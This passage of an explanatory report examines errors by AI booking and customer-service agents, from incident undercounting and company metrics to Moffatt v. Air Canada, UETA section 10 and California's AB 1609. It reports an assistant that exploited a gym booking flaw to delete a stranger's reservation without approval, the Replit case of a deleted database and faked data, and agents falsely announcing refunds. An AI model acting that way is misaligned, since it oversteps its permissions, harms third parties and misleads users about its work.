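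eBay has banned third-party shopping bots, and United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, according to Stoltz's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026). United's stated concerns include unwanted purchases, changed reservations and spent air miles, as Grace L. reports in *AI Flight Bookings* (2026). A ban may make it harder for customers to get a refund after an assistant's mistake, because the company can argue that the customer broke its terms.

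### A stranger's place in a gym class

In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reported that a personal assistant had exploited a flaw in an Australian gym's booking system and deleted someone else's reservation. The user, Andrew, had asked for a place in a class and had not approved this method, according to Tiarsmith's *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (2026). TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* appears to describe the same case. It gives the request as "move me to the top of the list" and identifies the assistant as Claude, used through the agent software OpenClaw.

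Checking the slots would not have revealed this error, since the assistant was trying to get its user what he wanted. Asking Andrew to confirm his own booking would not have helped either, unless the question mentioned the other person. The gym could have prevented the deletion by letting each member's login cancel only that member's bookings. The law on such cases is unsettled, and lawyers disagree about who is responsible.

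### Why public incidents undercount silent errors

An error becomes a public incident only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and publishes an account that others repeat. The errors above were all easy to notice. Lemkin lost a database that he was working on, and Bhatia was still writing the email when it went out. If an assistant books a table for the wrong Friday, the restaurant has no similar reason to look for a mistake, and a customer who arrives on the 11th and finds no table may blame a member of staff.

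News coverage can greatly misrepresent how common different kinds of AI error are. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 dramatic errors, all of which are noticed, and one in ten becomes a news story. They also make 10,000 quiet errors, of which half are noticed, and one in a thousand of those becomes a story. The news then contains 100 stories about dramatic errors and 5 about quiet ones, so dramatic errors appear 20 times as common as quiet ones when they are actually a tenth as common.

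Many complaints also never become documented incidents. Smart Customer describes unverified online reviews by travellers who blame AI for costly mistakes, including one who says it cancelled a $650 trip without consent. Travellers usually cannot tell whether a language model, an employee or a fault in ordinary software cancelled a trip, so some may wrongly blame AI and others may not realize it was involved.

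Incident collections can also exaggerate individual cases. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. These collections show what can go wrong, but not how often. Measuring frequency would require auditing a random sample of conversations and records, including those nobody has complained about.

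### Company figures and human error rates

Companies often publish the share of requests that their agents resolve, but this does not measure how many records are correct. The customer-service software company Ada claims in *From Cancelled to Confirmed*, an advertisement for an online event, that early airline adopters resolve more than 80% of cases without staff. The same page cites Ada's finding that only 24% of consumers say AI fully resolved their issue. The figures do not contradict each other because they cover different groups, but neither measures how many bookings were wrong. If an agent falsely announces a refund and the customer leaves satisfied, a company may count the case as resolved.

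Hippocratic AI's audit of patient calls is closer to what is needed because it counted appointments that the agent announced but did not book. However, it does not include a rate for human schedulers.

Staff also mishear dates and open the wrong customer's account, so it matters how agents compare with them. τ-bench and VAmoS Bench do not show whether agents make more errors than staff, because neither compares agents with employees doing the same work. A fair comparison would give both groups the same kinds of request and check the resulting records in the same way.

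A comparison of an agent with human staff should count the errors that remain after corrections. In an invented example, staff get 200 of 10,000 bookings wrong, and they or the customers correct 150 in time. An agent gets 100 of the same bookings wrong, but only 20 are corrected. The agent makes half as many errors but leaves 80 wrong bookings, compared with 50 for the staff. A software error can also affect many customers before anyone notices, for example if an agent misreads "next Friday" the same way every time.

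### Wrong information in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on who pays for a chatbot's mistake concerns wrong information given to a customer rather than a wrong database record. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced fare retroactively. He bought a ticket, and the airline later refused the discount because its policy did not allow retroactive applications. The law firm DWW notes that the chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct rule.

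The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A company is liable for this if it owes the customer a duty of care and carelessly makes a misleading statement, and the customer reasonably relies on the statement and loses money as a result. The tribunal found that all these conditions were met and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

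Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another.

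This reasoning would also apply to many false successes. If an agent tells a customer that it has cancelled a hotel room when it hasn't, and the hotel charges for the night, the customer has lost money by relying on a false statement from the company. The conversation in the original case took place in the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was probably a simpler program, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

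The argument applies less well to a wrong record. If an agent books 18 December for a customer who asked for the 11th, and confirms only "Friday at 7:30", the customer could argue that the confirmation was misleading or that the restaurant broke its agreement. If the confirmation gave the full date and the customer approved it, the restaurant has a better defence, because the customer only had to read the message, whereas Moffatt would have had to compare two parts of a website. The ruling does not bind other courts, even in Canada, and courts elsewhere may reason differently.

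### Whose error can a customer undo?

The United States has a rule for mistakes in automated transactions. It is in section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can undo the resulting transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. After learning of the error, the individual must also:

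- promptly tell the other party about it, and that they did not intend to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return anything they received, or destroy it if the other party asks for that;
- not have used or benefited from what they received.

A company cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions. The duty to give notice begins when the person learns of the error, even if that is weeks later.

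The rule covers only the individual's own errors, so it does not apply to most errors in this field. The table applies the rule to a restaurant booking. Its answers are interpretations of the text, not court decisions.

| What happens | Can the customer undo the booking under this rule? |
|---|---|
| The customer types 50 people instead of 5, and the agent books at once | Probably yes |
| The customer types 50, and the agent first asks them to approve a table for 50 | Probably no, because they could have corrected it |
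| The customer asks for 11 December, and the agent books the 18th | Probably no, because the customer made no error |
| The agent asks about the 18th, and the customer approves it without noticing | Probably no, because the question gave them a chance to object |
| The customer's own assistant books a table that nobody requested | Unclear |

In the third case, section 10 leaves the matter to other law, such as the law of mistake, and to any contract between the parties. The customer may still have a strong claim, because they never agreed to the 18th. But the rule for automated transactions oddly gives clearer protection to a customer who mistypes a number than to one whose request the agent misreads.

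The last case resembles the reports about Instinct. The restaurant would say that the booking came from the customer's side and that its website had a page for checking the details. The customer would answer that only the assistant saw that page. The Act's drafters had simpler programs in mind, and its text does not make clear whether an assistant's mistake counts as the individual's own.

Even when the rule applies, it only cancels the transaction. Cancelling the booking for the 18th does not provide a table on the 11th or pay for a wasted journey. The rule also does not help a stranger whose booking an agent has deleted, because the stranger took no part in the transaction. That person would have to rely on their own agreement with the restaurant or gym.

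### California's rule on reaching a person

Customers who discover an error need someone who can correct it. California's AB 1609, which the governor approved on 28 September 2026, adds a chapter on customer-service chatbots to the state's Business and Professions Code (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in revenue must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or arrange a callback. Fines can reach $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

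Analyses of earlier versions of the bill give more detail, but the legislature may have changed these points before the final vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes the April version, which required a good-faith effort during a ten-hour business day and exempted certain utilities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis defines a customer as a person whose account address is in California. In May, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, said businesses would also have to disclose when customers were dealing with AI. A spring analysis by the California Legislature states that public prosecutors could enforce the bill but that it gave customers no right to sue.

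A large airline would have to comply, but a single restaurant like The House would almost certainly fall below the revenue limit. The law also sets no standard for correct records and does not specify who pays for a wrong one. It could help a customer who sees an unexpected charge and wants a person to reverse it, but a customer who doesn't know their table is booked for the wrong Friday has no reason to ask for a person.
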